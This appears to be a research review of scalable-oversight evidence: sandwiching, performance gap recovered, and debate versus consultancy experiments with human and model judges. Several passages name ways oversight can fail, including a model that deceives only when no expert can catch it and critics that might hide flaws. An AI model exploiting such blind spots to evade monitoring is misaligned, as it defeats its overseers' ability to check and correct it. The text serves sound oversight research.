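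The task also differs from the medical example because users are the authority on what they want from a website. A high score shows that the system is good at finding out their wishes, but not that a non-expert could notice if the model had made a technical mistake or hidden something. Zhou and colleagues say the system is not intended for safety-critical uses.

They then trained the model that asks the questions, which is closer to Cotra's original proposal than the earlier studies were. When they rewarded it only for getting fewer "don't care" replies, its score rose by less than one percentage point in the setting they trained it for. It rose by about three points when they added rewards based on how well the documents matched the hidden requirements. But those rewards come from the evaluator, who is supposed to stay out of the supervision, so the larger gain doesn't count as a sandwiching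 result.

### What a positive result supports

A positive result shows how close particular non-experts, with a particular aid and model, came to expert judgement on particular tasks. In a 2022 experiment with exam questions, four people who could chat with a model averaged 75% on 100 questions, where experts might have scored 90%. This doesn't show whether other people would do as well with another model or on other tasks.

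A sandwiching experiment can still be useful in a safety case when experts exist but are scarce. Suppose a company wants general staff to review an AI system's legal work because it employs only a few lawyers. It could run the experiment with its own staff on its own kind of work, and the lawyers could keep marking a random sample after the system goes into use. The safety case would then rest on a direct measurement of the actual reviewers.

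Researchers who work on scalable oversight are mostly concerned with a harder case, in which the system is better than any expert. The experiments support conclusions about this case only by analogy, with today's non-experts standing in for future experts. But the experiments rely on an expert to score the results. In the harder case, nobody would have the right answers, so nobody could report that the supervisors came within 15 points of them.

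Experts, or their answer keys, also help participants in less obvious ways. Bowman and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each question so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This seems to have taught them little, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The participants in *Confirmation bias* knew that the model was usually right, which the researchers could tell them only because they had the answers. And if researchers try ten aids and recommend the one with the best score, they have used the answer key to choose the aid, which people supervising a system more capable than any expert could not do.

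Problems that an expert can mark may also differ from those that no expert can. If an expert can mark an answer, at least one person can follow the reasons for it, and a good explanation might help a non-expert follow them too. Some problems beyond every expert may have no explanation that anyone could follow in a reasonable time. Bowkis and colleagues recommend sandwiching experiments on tasks without clear criteria for success, which would be an improvement on multiple-choice questions. But they warn that the leading methods may not scale beyond human level, and say that researchers must find other ways to evaluate them there.

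The best reply to this objection is that researchers can repeat the experiment with each new generation of models and with different supervisors. If first-year law students and experienced lawyers reached the same accuracy with an aid, their accuracy would depend mostly on the aid, and it would be odd if the aid stopped working just above the level of the best lawyer. Bowman and colleagues hope for methods that succeed at the first attempt, without expert feedback, on a wide range of tasks with increasingly capable models. They think this would suggest that the methods are ready for superhuman systems in at least some important ways.

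None of the studies so far set out to measure such a trend. The trend would be decent evidence about a system slightly better than the best experts, but weaker evidence the more the system surpassed them. Each repetition of the experiment needs experts who are better than the model, so fewer tasks are suitable as models improve. Relying on the trend also means assuming that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone can check its answers, yet a model that deceived people only when no expert could catch it would pass every experiment in the series.

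Failing a sandwiching experiment is strong evidence against an oversight method, but passing is only modest evidence for it. If non-experts using an aid can't find model errors that are obvious to experts, there is little reason to think that experts could use the same aid to find the errors of a system that knows more than they do. A method that works beyond expert level should pass this easier test, but many methods that don't might pass it too. A failure counts heavily only if the trial was fair. For example, GPT-4's research suggestions did not help people in 2025, but a stronger model might write better ones.

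## What "performance gap recovered" measures

Sandwiching experiments are slow because they need people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small language model. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know whether a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels would copy the weaker model's mistakes or outperform it. They introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) to put the answer in one number:

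PGR = (method score − baseline score) / (ceiling score − baseline score)

In their experiments, the baseline is the accuracy of the weak supervisor. The method score is the accuracy of the strong model, or student, after training on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 50%. PGR is 0% when the student only matches its supervisor and 100% when it matches the ceiling.

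### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. They trained a small model on the correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained one copy of a larger model on the small model's labels and another copy on the correct labels, and compared the two.

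The experiments covered three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, converted into yes-or-no questions. The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. The reward modelling task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

| Task family | PGR with plain training | PGR with the best additions |
|---|---|---|
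| Language tasks | About 50% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 30–40%, partly by using correct answers to decide when to stop training |

The improvement on language tasks came from an extra training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. In chess, the researchers trained a series of models of increasing size, each on labels generated by the one before.

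The weakest result, for reward modeling, matters most for oversight because reward models serve as judges when developers use them to score a system's outputs during training. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

A student can outperform its supervisor because it already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the weak labels mainly show it which task to do. It also has trouble reproducing a smaller model's mistakes. To test how much this difficulty matters, the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into each question, which made the label very easy to copy. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence term.

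They also made sets of faulty labels with the same number of errors but different patterns, and PGR varied widely across these sets. Students can often ignore random errors, but they quickly learn a simple pattern, such as wrong labels on all the longest questions. PGR therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes as well as how many. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that the best supervisor depends on the student, because students differ in which errors they inherit.

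### Forty-five per cent of a small gap

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) provides a worked example. A model trained to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward, reached an accuracy of 0.7263. When a critic argued against each solution before the weaker model gave its verdict, accuracy was 0.7474. A model trained on the correct answers reached 0.7730.

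PGR = (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

Debate thus raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, cutting the share of wrong answers from 27.4% to 25.3%. Debate removed about one in 13 errors, though a reader who saw only "45% performance gap recovered" might think it removed almost half. Even a PGR of 100% would have left 22.7% of the answers wrong. Kenton and colleagues call the absolute effect small and put more weight on how well accuracy held up as training went on.

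The 45% is also imprecise because the gap between baseline and ceiling is less than five points. The next table shows what PGR would be if one of the three accuracies were a point lower or higher.

| Accuracy that changes | PGR if one point lower | PGR if one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55% | 30% |
| Method | 24% | 67% |
| Ceiling | 57% | 37% |

All three scores come from a limited number of questions, so all three contain sampling error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of PGR, meaning the typical size of its own sampling error, is approximately

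(1/G) × √(s_m² + (1 − PGR)² × s_b² + PGR² × s_c²),

where G is the gap between ceiling and baseline, and s_m, s_b and s_c are the standard errors of the method, baseline and ceiling scores. Halving the gap doubles the error in PGR, even if researchers measure each score as carefully as before.

The lower bounds that Kenton and colleagues give for their accuracies imply standard errors of about 0.5 points for both the method and the baseline, and 0.7 points for the ceiling. PGR then has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 74%. If the measurement errors stayed the same, a gap of 40 points would reduce PGR's standard error to under 2 points, while a gap of one point would raise it to about 68 points, making the ratio useless.

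Even this interval is probably too narrow. Kenton and colleagues warn that they counted several attempts at the same question as separate trials, which makes their results look more certain than they are. The ceiling also comes from a single training run, and another run might have ended somewhat higher or lower. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really beat the baseline at 99.87%, though the same warning about repeated attempts applies. The data support the ranking of the two methods much better than they support the figure of 45%.

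Researchers run into small gaps in practice. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on 25 datasets and had to exclude four because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all did almost perfectly. One of its graphs of related experiments omits some points with extremely low PGRs. Choosing models that differ widely in performance avoids the problem, but it means PGR works best where there is a lot of room for improvement, and a system accurate enough for a demanding safety claim might leave very little.

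### Two figures with different baselines

Kenton and colleagues used a rival training method as the baseline, while Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor. The choice of baseline changes the result a great deal. The judge in the debate study could solve 66.70% of the problems by itself, and using that score as the baseline raises debate's PGR to 76% for the same trained model.

| Baseline | Ceiling | Share of the gap that debate closed |
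|---|---|---|
| Rival training method (72.63%) | Model trained on correct answers (77.30%) | 45% |
| Weak judge working alone (66.70%) | Model trained on correct answers (77.30%) | 76% |
| Rival training method (72.63%) | Perfect score (100%) | 8% |

Measured against the weak judge's score, the rival method already has a PGR of 56%, so most of debate's 76% can't be credited to debate itself. The rival method is the better baseline for measuring what debate adds, while the weak supervisor is better for measuring how far a student can surpass its teacher. The 45% from the debate study and the 50% that Burns and colleagues found on language tasks don't show that the two methods are about equally good, because the first figure uses the rival method as its baseline and the second uses the weak supervisor.

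Other researchers change the ceiling as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) measure the gap between an untrained model and a perfect score. Their best method closed 82% of that gap on a set of deception tests. The formula looks the same as PGR, but the result would mean something different even on the same tests.

The weak supervisor is a particularly poor baseline when the student is already better than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the student scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition before this training, while its smaller teacher scored 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the teacher reduced its score to about 50%. The paper's own method pushes the student in the direction that reinforcement learning had moved the teacher, which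 raised the student's score to 63.1%.

Feng and colleagues report these accuracies but don't calculate a PGR from them. Suppose the ceiling were 70%, an invented figure. With the teacher as baseline, the student's PGR would be 29% before training and 63% afterwards. With the untrained student as baseline, its PGR after training would be 48%.

PGR can be positive even when training made the model worse. Burns and colleagues found that some student models trained on chess with very weak supervisors performed worse than the same model with no extra training. Comparing the students only with their supervisors would not have revealed this.

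A developer with a few correct labels could instead train the strong model on those and ignore the weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore uses a second measure alongside PGR, which divides the error of a strong model trained on the few correct labels by the error of one trained on weak labels. If this ratio is below 1, the weak labels were not worth using, however high the PGR.

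### A ceiling that nobody can measure

Researchers need a training set of correct answers to find the ceiling. A developer who had such a set for the real task would train on it and would not need a weak supervisor. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), which still uses PGR in its mathematical theory, describes the ceiling as capabilities "accessible only via ground truth supervision".

Nobody could mark the answers on tasks that people cannot check, so the other two scores would be missing too, as with sandwiching. A safety case that covers such tasks can therefore cite a PGR only from a substitute task.

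Researchers can also use correct answers as part of the training method. Students in the 2023 experiments often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when students scored best against the correct answers raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't treat it as a valid method. They checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, but kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of those checks.

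In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answers instead of labelling them. The critic alone solved 40% of 60 competition problems, but its comments helped the stronger model improve from 43 correct answers (71.67%) to 45 (75.00%). This step did not require known answers. To train the stronger model, however, the researchers kept only critiques that led to a correct revised answer, and a developer could not apply that filter to a task with no known answers.

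If researchers train the ceiling model badly, the ceiling drops and every method's PGR goes up. In their reward modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues found that extra training on conversation text helped the student, so they gave the ceiling model the same training to keep the comparison fair. PGR still rose by 10 to 20 points.

### Why researchers use it

A low score can result from poor supervision or from a task that is too hard for the student, and PGR, unlike accuracy alone, distinguishes the two. A student that scores 70% when the ceiling is 71% has learned nearly everything correct labels could have taught it. If the ceiling is 95%, the same score means the supervision is failing badly. PGR also puts tasks of different difficulty on a common scale, so researchers can take a median across 22 datasets.

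PGR is also easy to measure. The experiments need no human participants and work with any pair of models that differ enough in ability. Since a program can calculate the score, researchers can leave the search for better methods to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* and reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of them had tuned by hand.

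Trends in PGR may be the most useful results for oversight. With a given supervisor, PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but fell in chess. A method whose PGR falls as the ability gap between supervisor and student widens is a poor candidate for supervising superhuman systems, even if its current score is high.

A higher PGR supports ranking one method above another within a single test setting, where the supervisor, student, questions and ceiling all stay the same. There, PGR is accuracy on a different scale, so both measures put the methods in the same order. When the student changes, the two orders can differ. In an image recognition test, Burns and colleagues used one supervisor, with an accuracy of 56.6%, to train two students. One reached 60.7% and the other 64.2%, but the less accurate student had the higher PGR, 57.8% against 41.5%, because its ceiling was much lower.

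Rankings may not carry over to new settings either. The confidence term that did well for GPT-4 did slightly worse than plain training when the students were smaller. In EleutherAI's experiments with small open models, it did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Why a safety claim needs an error rate

Systems with the same PGR can have very different error rates. If the baseline accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 70%, a method with a PGR of 90% reaches 69% accuracy and gets 31 answers in 100 wrong. If the baseline is 98% and the ceiling is 99.9%, the same PGR gives 99.71% accuracy, or about 3 errors in 1,000 answers, which is roughly a hundredth of the first error rate.

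Anyone who knows the baseline and the ceiling can convert PGR back into an error rate, but then the error rate is the number to put in the safety case. For example, the debate-based argument of Buhl and colleagues multiplies an error rate by the number of decisions and the largest loss each can cause, so PGR can't be used in it directly.

The severity of errors also matters, but an average over questions doesn't capture it. Suppose a baseline model makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 answers, 20 of them serious, and the ceiling model makes 1,000 errors. A new method makes 1,500 errors, 30 of them serious. Its PGR is 50%, even though serious errors rose from 20 to 30. A developer would have to count serious errors separately to detect the increase.

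Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept. They do not recommend deploying them and did not offer their results as evidence of safety. They say developers need extremely high reliability for high-stakes uses and "will not get this from strong benchmark performance alone". They also want to know when and why a method works, including why the same training recovered half of the gap on language tasks but only a tenth in reward modelling.

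## What debate accuracy gains show

Like PGR, a debate accuracy gain can be large only because the baseline score was low. The gain also depends on whether the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't, and on whether the judge is a person or a language model. Nearly all experiments so far have measured verdicts without training a model on them, so they don't show how debate works as a training signal.

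### Evidence the judge can't see

The earliest results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about long stories. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story to judge which answer was right. The workers did best with the story and quotations the writers had picked out, and adding the writers' arguments didn't help. The group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without any arguments, 72.8% with arguments for both sides and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

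Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let judges read the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, amounting to at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single adviser argued for one answer. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies.

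Michael and colleagues expect this advantage to grow as debaters improve. In 46% of the judges' errors after debates, the honest debater had overlooked a good argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often. Advisers had obscured the evidence in 52% of the errors after consultancies, and they would do so more often as they became more skilled. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they might not have found the right prompts.

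Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the story was also hidden from the judges. Debate helped both human judges and weaker model judges, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat a model judge that answered the question by itself.

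Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the gain in hidden-text experiments comes from debaters finding evidence rather than better checking. A judge who knows nothing about a story will learn from genuine quotations even if the arguments around them are poor, and two opponents will quote passages that favour each side.

Which experiments are relevant to cite depends on whether the reviewer lacks time to read the material or the expertise to judge it. A reviewer who has time for only ten of the 10,000 documents an AI system has read is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story. If the reviewer has a whole research paper but can't tell whether its method is sound, the hidden-text results are a poor guide, and the experiments where the judge could see everything are a closer match.

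### What debate is compared with

Michael and colleagues randomly assigned the adviser in their consultancy condition an answer to defend, so the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. They intended this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model may learn to sound right even when it is wrong. The even split also gave judges the same starting odds in consultancy as in debate.

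*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. That makes consultancy a sensible comparison for a developer considering adding a second model. But most deployed models are right much more than half the time. Suppose the judges accepted 90% of right answers and rejected 58% of wrong ones (an invented split), which averages to 74% when half the answers are right. With an adviser that was right 95% of the time, the same judges would score about 88%, which is better than the 84% for debate, but they would still miss 42% of the wrong answers. A more accurate adviser can therefore eliminate debate's advantage in the accuracy score without making the judge any better at catching errors.

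It also matters whether judges in the comparison condition hear both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with two alternatives. In one, judges heard a single adviser, and in the other, they heard two advisers who argued for opposite answers but never responded to each other. The models had been trained to win debates.

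| Judge's accuracy (%) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Two separate advisers | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| One adviser | 73.5 | 56.7 |

Debate beat the single adviser by nine points on both sets of questions. Against two advisers, its lead was 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. Most of the benefit came from hearing a case for each answer, and the argument between the debaters added little. A developer who reported only the nine-point lead would be crediting debate with gains that a simpler arrangement could produce.

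Beating consultancy does not make debate the best method available. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a rival procedure that did better than debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Weak judges consistently did better with it, while stronger judges did better with debate.

### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of people and models as judges. It covers 507 human judgements in five experiments. Each question offered one true and one false statement about one of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft or 3D-printed organs. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them.

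Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, each defended one statement over three rounds. Participants chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards, and weren't allowed to look anything up. The researchers made sure about half the participants started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

The main result comes from the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. The number who answered correctly rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. The p-value, which is the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect, was .028 after a correction for the number of tests.

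That is reasonable evidence that debate changed people's minds for the better, but much weaker evidence that it made them good judges. They chose correctly between two statements 57.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. More than half of the 16-point gain came from raising the group's accuracy to 50%. Among people who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading a debate in which the other side had a full chance to correct them.

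In the consultancy experiment, 80 people each questioned a single adviser. Their accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose. This favours debate, because people who become more confident without becoming more accurate are less likely to ask for a second check.

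After debates, people's confidence was a useful but not very strong guide to their accuracy. Of the verdicts they gave with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, but these made up only just over a quarter of all verdicts.

Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same general subject. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, but the p-value for the later score, compared with guessing, was 1.0 after correction. Plausible values for that score ranged from 49% to 67%. The data are compatible with either a useful amount of transfer or none, so a safety case couldn't rely on this result.

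Combining verdicts worked better. The researchers took existing answers from people who had read the same debate, combined them in groups of three, and gave more weight to more confident votes. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). The group members never met. When other participants discussed a debate with each other, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% to 62.2%), but they became more confident.

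### Debate with model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to a range of language models. The next table shows the results for models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) | Could the change be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | Unlikely (p = .044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | Yes (p = .16) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | Possibly (p = .068) |
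| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Very unlikely (p < .01) |
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Unlikely (p = .028) |

Gemma, a small open model, had the clearest fall in accuracy and ended up slightly worse than a coin toss. Claude Sonnet 4 also seemed to get worse, but the evidence is weaker. Sonnet's accuracy fell by a similar amount under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The judges rank very differently by the gains in this table than by their final scores. People gained 16 points but were still wrong 42% of the time, while GPT-5.2 gained less than six points and was wrong about 10% of the time. At least on these questions, GPT-5.2 is the more useful judge for a safety case that limits undetected errors.

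The likely explanation is that the models already knew most of the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and a judge that was already 85% accurate had little to gain from these debates. The researchers therefore told some models to hold a particular general belief, which was false for half of them. This lowered accuracy before the debate to around 50%, leaving much more room for improvement, but the results were still mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards its assigned belief after debate, becoming slightly more accurate when the belief was true and less accurate when it was false, although both shifts were small enough to be chance.

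A model instructed to believe something may not behave like a person who believes it, so this is uncertain evidence about real prior beliefs. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. The questions depend on facts rather than long chains of reasoning and are somewhat unlike the work for which developers would need debate.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a different form of debate in May 2026. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and explains why. A weaker model, which sees the whole problem and the whole solution, then judges whether the solution is right. Neither copy has to defend an assigned position. The problems were 976 programming tasks, where hidden tests gave the correct verdict, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.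 In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The main measure was macro-F1. For one type of answer, say the right ones, F1 combines two things: how many of the right answers the judge accepted, and how many of the accepted answers were right. The formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the right answers that the judge accepted, FP the wrong answers it accepted and FN the right answers it rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for wrong answers. Its purpose is to penalise a judge who always says yes. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, for example, a judge that accepted every solution would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its score for wrong answers would be zero.

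In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update published in June by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no detectable difference for the other two. The 7-point gain comes from one of the three pairings when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The table gives results under the original instructions. Its accuracy gains come from the paper, and its last column is derived from the paper's error counts.

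| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Wrong answers the judge still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 10.8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 10.9 | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 7.6 | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 1.3 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.6 | 43% |

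For the three pairings that improved, most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers, which is the improvement oversight needs. The third judge in the table accepted about 60% of wrong solutions after hearing only the proposer, and 33% after debate. Even the best of these judges accepted more than one wrong answer in five. A safety claim that allows the judge to miss only one serious error in 100 would require a far lower rate.

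A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might unfairly favour debate. A judge who guesses at random gets a higher macro-F1 by accepting half the answers than by accepting 90%, so debate could seem to help just by making judges accept fewer answers. The researchers responded by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, a measure on which random guessing scores 50% however many answers the judge accepts. The three pairings still gained 13 to 14 points on this measure, which settles the objection fairly well.

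### The two conditions

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between pairings to whether the critic gives the judge an advantage it can use. The critic has to tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the solution alone, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

In one of the programming tasks, a critic helped the judge reject a faulty program. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that a certain total equalled a requested value. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is five, but the program accepted requests for a total of three. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples from the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a requested total of three, got a total of five, and correctly rejected the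 program.

In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, incorrectly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Without a critic, this judge did some checking of its own in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of correct verdicts when a critic was present. Another language model labeled the transcripts, and nobody checked its labels against human ones, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

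The first condition also means the gain shrinks as the judge improves. The researchers reran the verdicts for one pairing with a larger judge, and with simpler instructions that no longer told the judge to be sceptical of the proposer.

| Judge and instructions | Macro-F1 without critic | Macro-F1 with debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, sceptical instructions | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 |
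| Smaller judge, simpler instructions | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7 |
| Larger judge, sceptical instructions | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Larger judge, simpler instructions | 0.820 | 0.839 | 2 (could be chance) |

The gain from debate fell from 14 points to 2 because the comparison condition improved, while the score with debate barely changed. A change of wording eliminated half of the original gain. Anyone who cites the 14-point gain would need to show that their own judge is as weak without help as the smaller judge was here.

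The June update added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight tests. One of the new gains was for the gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on code. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 when the proposer defended its solution unopposed, but it was 0.750 when the judge saw the solution with no defence. The proposer's defence had lowered the judge's score, and debate only brought it back to about where it was without one.

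On the pairings that improved, judges did as well after reading the critic's opening statement as after reading the full exchange, so the back-and-forth of debate contributed almost nothing. The method therefore needs less compute, but it is also less like the contest between two debaters in the safety argument of Buhl and colleagues. The same reader called the method a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and said that oversight research should be testing the adversarial setting. The researchers agreed that their version is not adversarial.

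### An audit before deployment

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone relies on debate. A developer would take a small sample of the tasks the system will face, with known answers. The developer would measure how well the critic separates right answers from wrong ones, how well the judge does so without help, and whether the judge checks the critic's points. Debate would go into use only where the critic is clearly ahead. If the audit went well and the judge did improve, the developer could make a claim of this form:

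> On tasks like those in the sample, this judge accepts fewer wrong answers after reading this critic's review than after reading the proposer's defence alone.

The claim that debate improves a judge's accuracy is useful, and the experiments make it believable for some pairings of models on code, logic and mathematics. But it doesn't establish how many wrong answers remain. An assurer, who decides whether the safety case holds, would also want the judge's miss rate on the same sample, preferably with serious errors counted separately. A developer who has labelled the sample for the audit can measure this by running the debates and counting the errors the judge misses.

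Counting is also safer than relying on the two conditions. The researchers identified the conditions by looking back at five pairings, and neither condition held in the two that failed. The results therefore don't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a critic no better than itself, or whether a much better critic would help a judge that doesn't check. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation a hypothesis. The audit also has to be repeated for each kind of task, because the gpt-oss results show that the same two models can gain on one and not on another.

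Like a sandwiching experiment, the audit needs known answers, so it suits work that experts can grade, but only in small amounts. The researchers say they don't know whether their results extend to fuzzier tasks.

An assurer should also examine how the judge performs when the critic is wrong. In the June update, the judge in the Qwen3.5-122B pairing had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on hard problems. Even so, the researchers concluded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping", which is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that this judge nearly always did its own checking. Apparently, a judge can carry out the steps of checking and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

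If so, the safety of the arrangement depends mostly on the critic. In these experiments, the critic was the same model as the proposer, so it may miss the same mistakes, and the judge came from the same family of models. The critics had no reason to hide the proposer's mistakes, but a safety case about a model that might deceive its supervisors would need separate evidence that the critic reports the flaws it finds.

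The audit must use the same judge as the safety case, because Carro and colleagues' results show that people and models do not always respond to debate in the same way, and neither do different models.

Finally, the answers and the records need checking. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that after debate, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The answer key was largely at fault. In one task, the instructions implied that 1 to 10 January was ten days, but the test program required nine, so it failed solutions that followed the instructions. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

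Poor records can also hide errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes debates between pairs of model judges that seemed to raise accuracy by as much as 32 points. When the software couldn't read a first verdict, it recorded answer A, and when it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. It didn't save the models' full responses, so nobody can now tell how much of the 32 points came from debate, and the researchers decline to treat it as a clean result. Unreadable verdicts could affect other studies too. When Elasky and colleagues simplified gpt-oss-20B's instructions, the share of its debate verdicts that were readable fell from over 99% to 87%. An assurer should ask for the full responses and a count of the verdicts that the software failed to read.

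## Whether results transfer from test models to deployed systems

A developer that tests an oversight method on its own models and tasks gets direct evidence about the system it plans to deploy, but most published results come from other models and tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so there is no track record to cite instead. Anyone who cites a laboratory result in a safety case therefore has to argue for its external validity, the extent to which it holds beyond the models, tasks and conditions tested.

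The deployed system can differ from the experiment in three main ways, and each difference calls for its own evidence.

| What changes | Evidence that the result carries over |
|---|---|
| The model is larger or more capable | Results from a series of models that correctly predicted the result for the next one |
| The task is different | Results on new datasets that nobody used while developing the method |
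| Nobody can check the answers | Results on checkable tasks that share the difficulties of uncheckable ones, plus a reason to think the model treats both alike |

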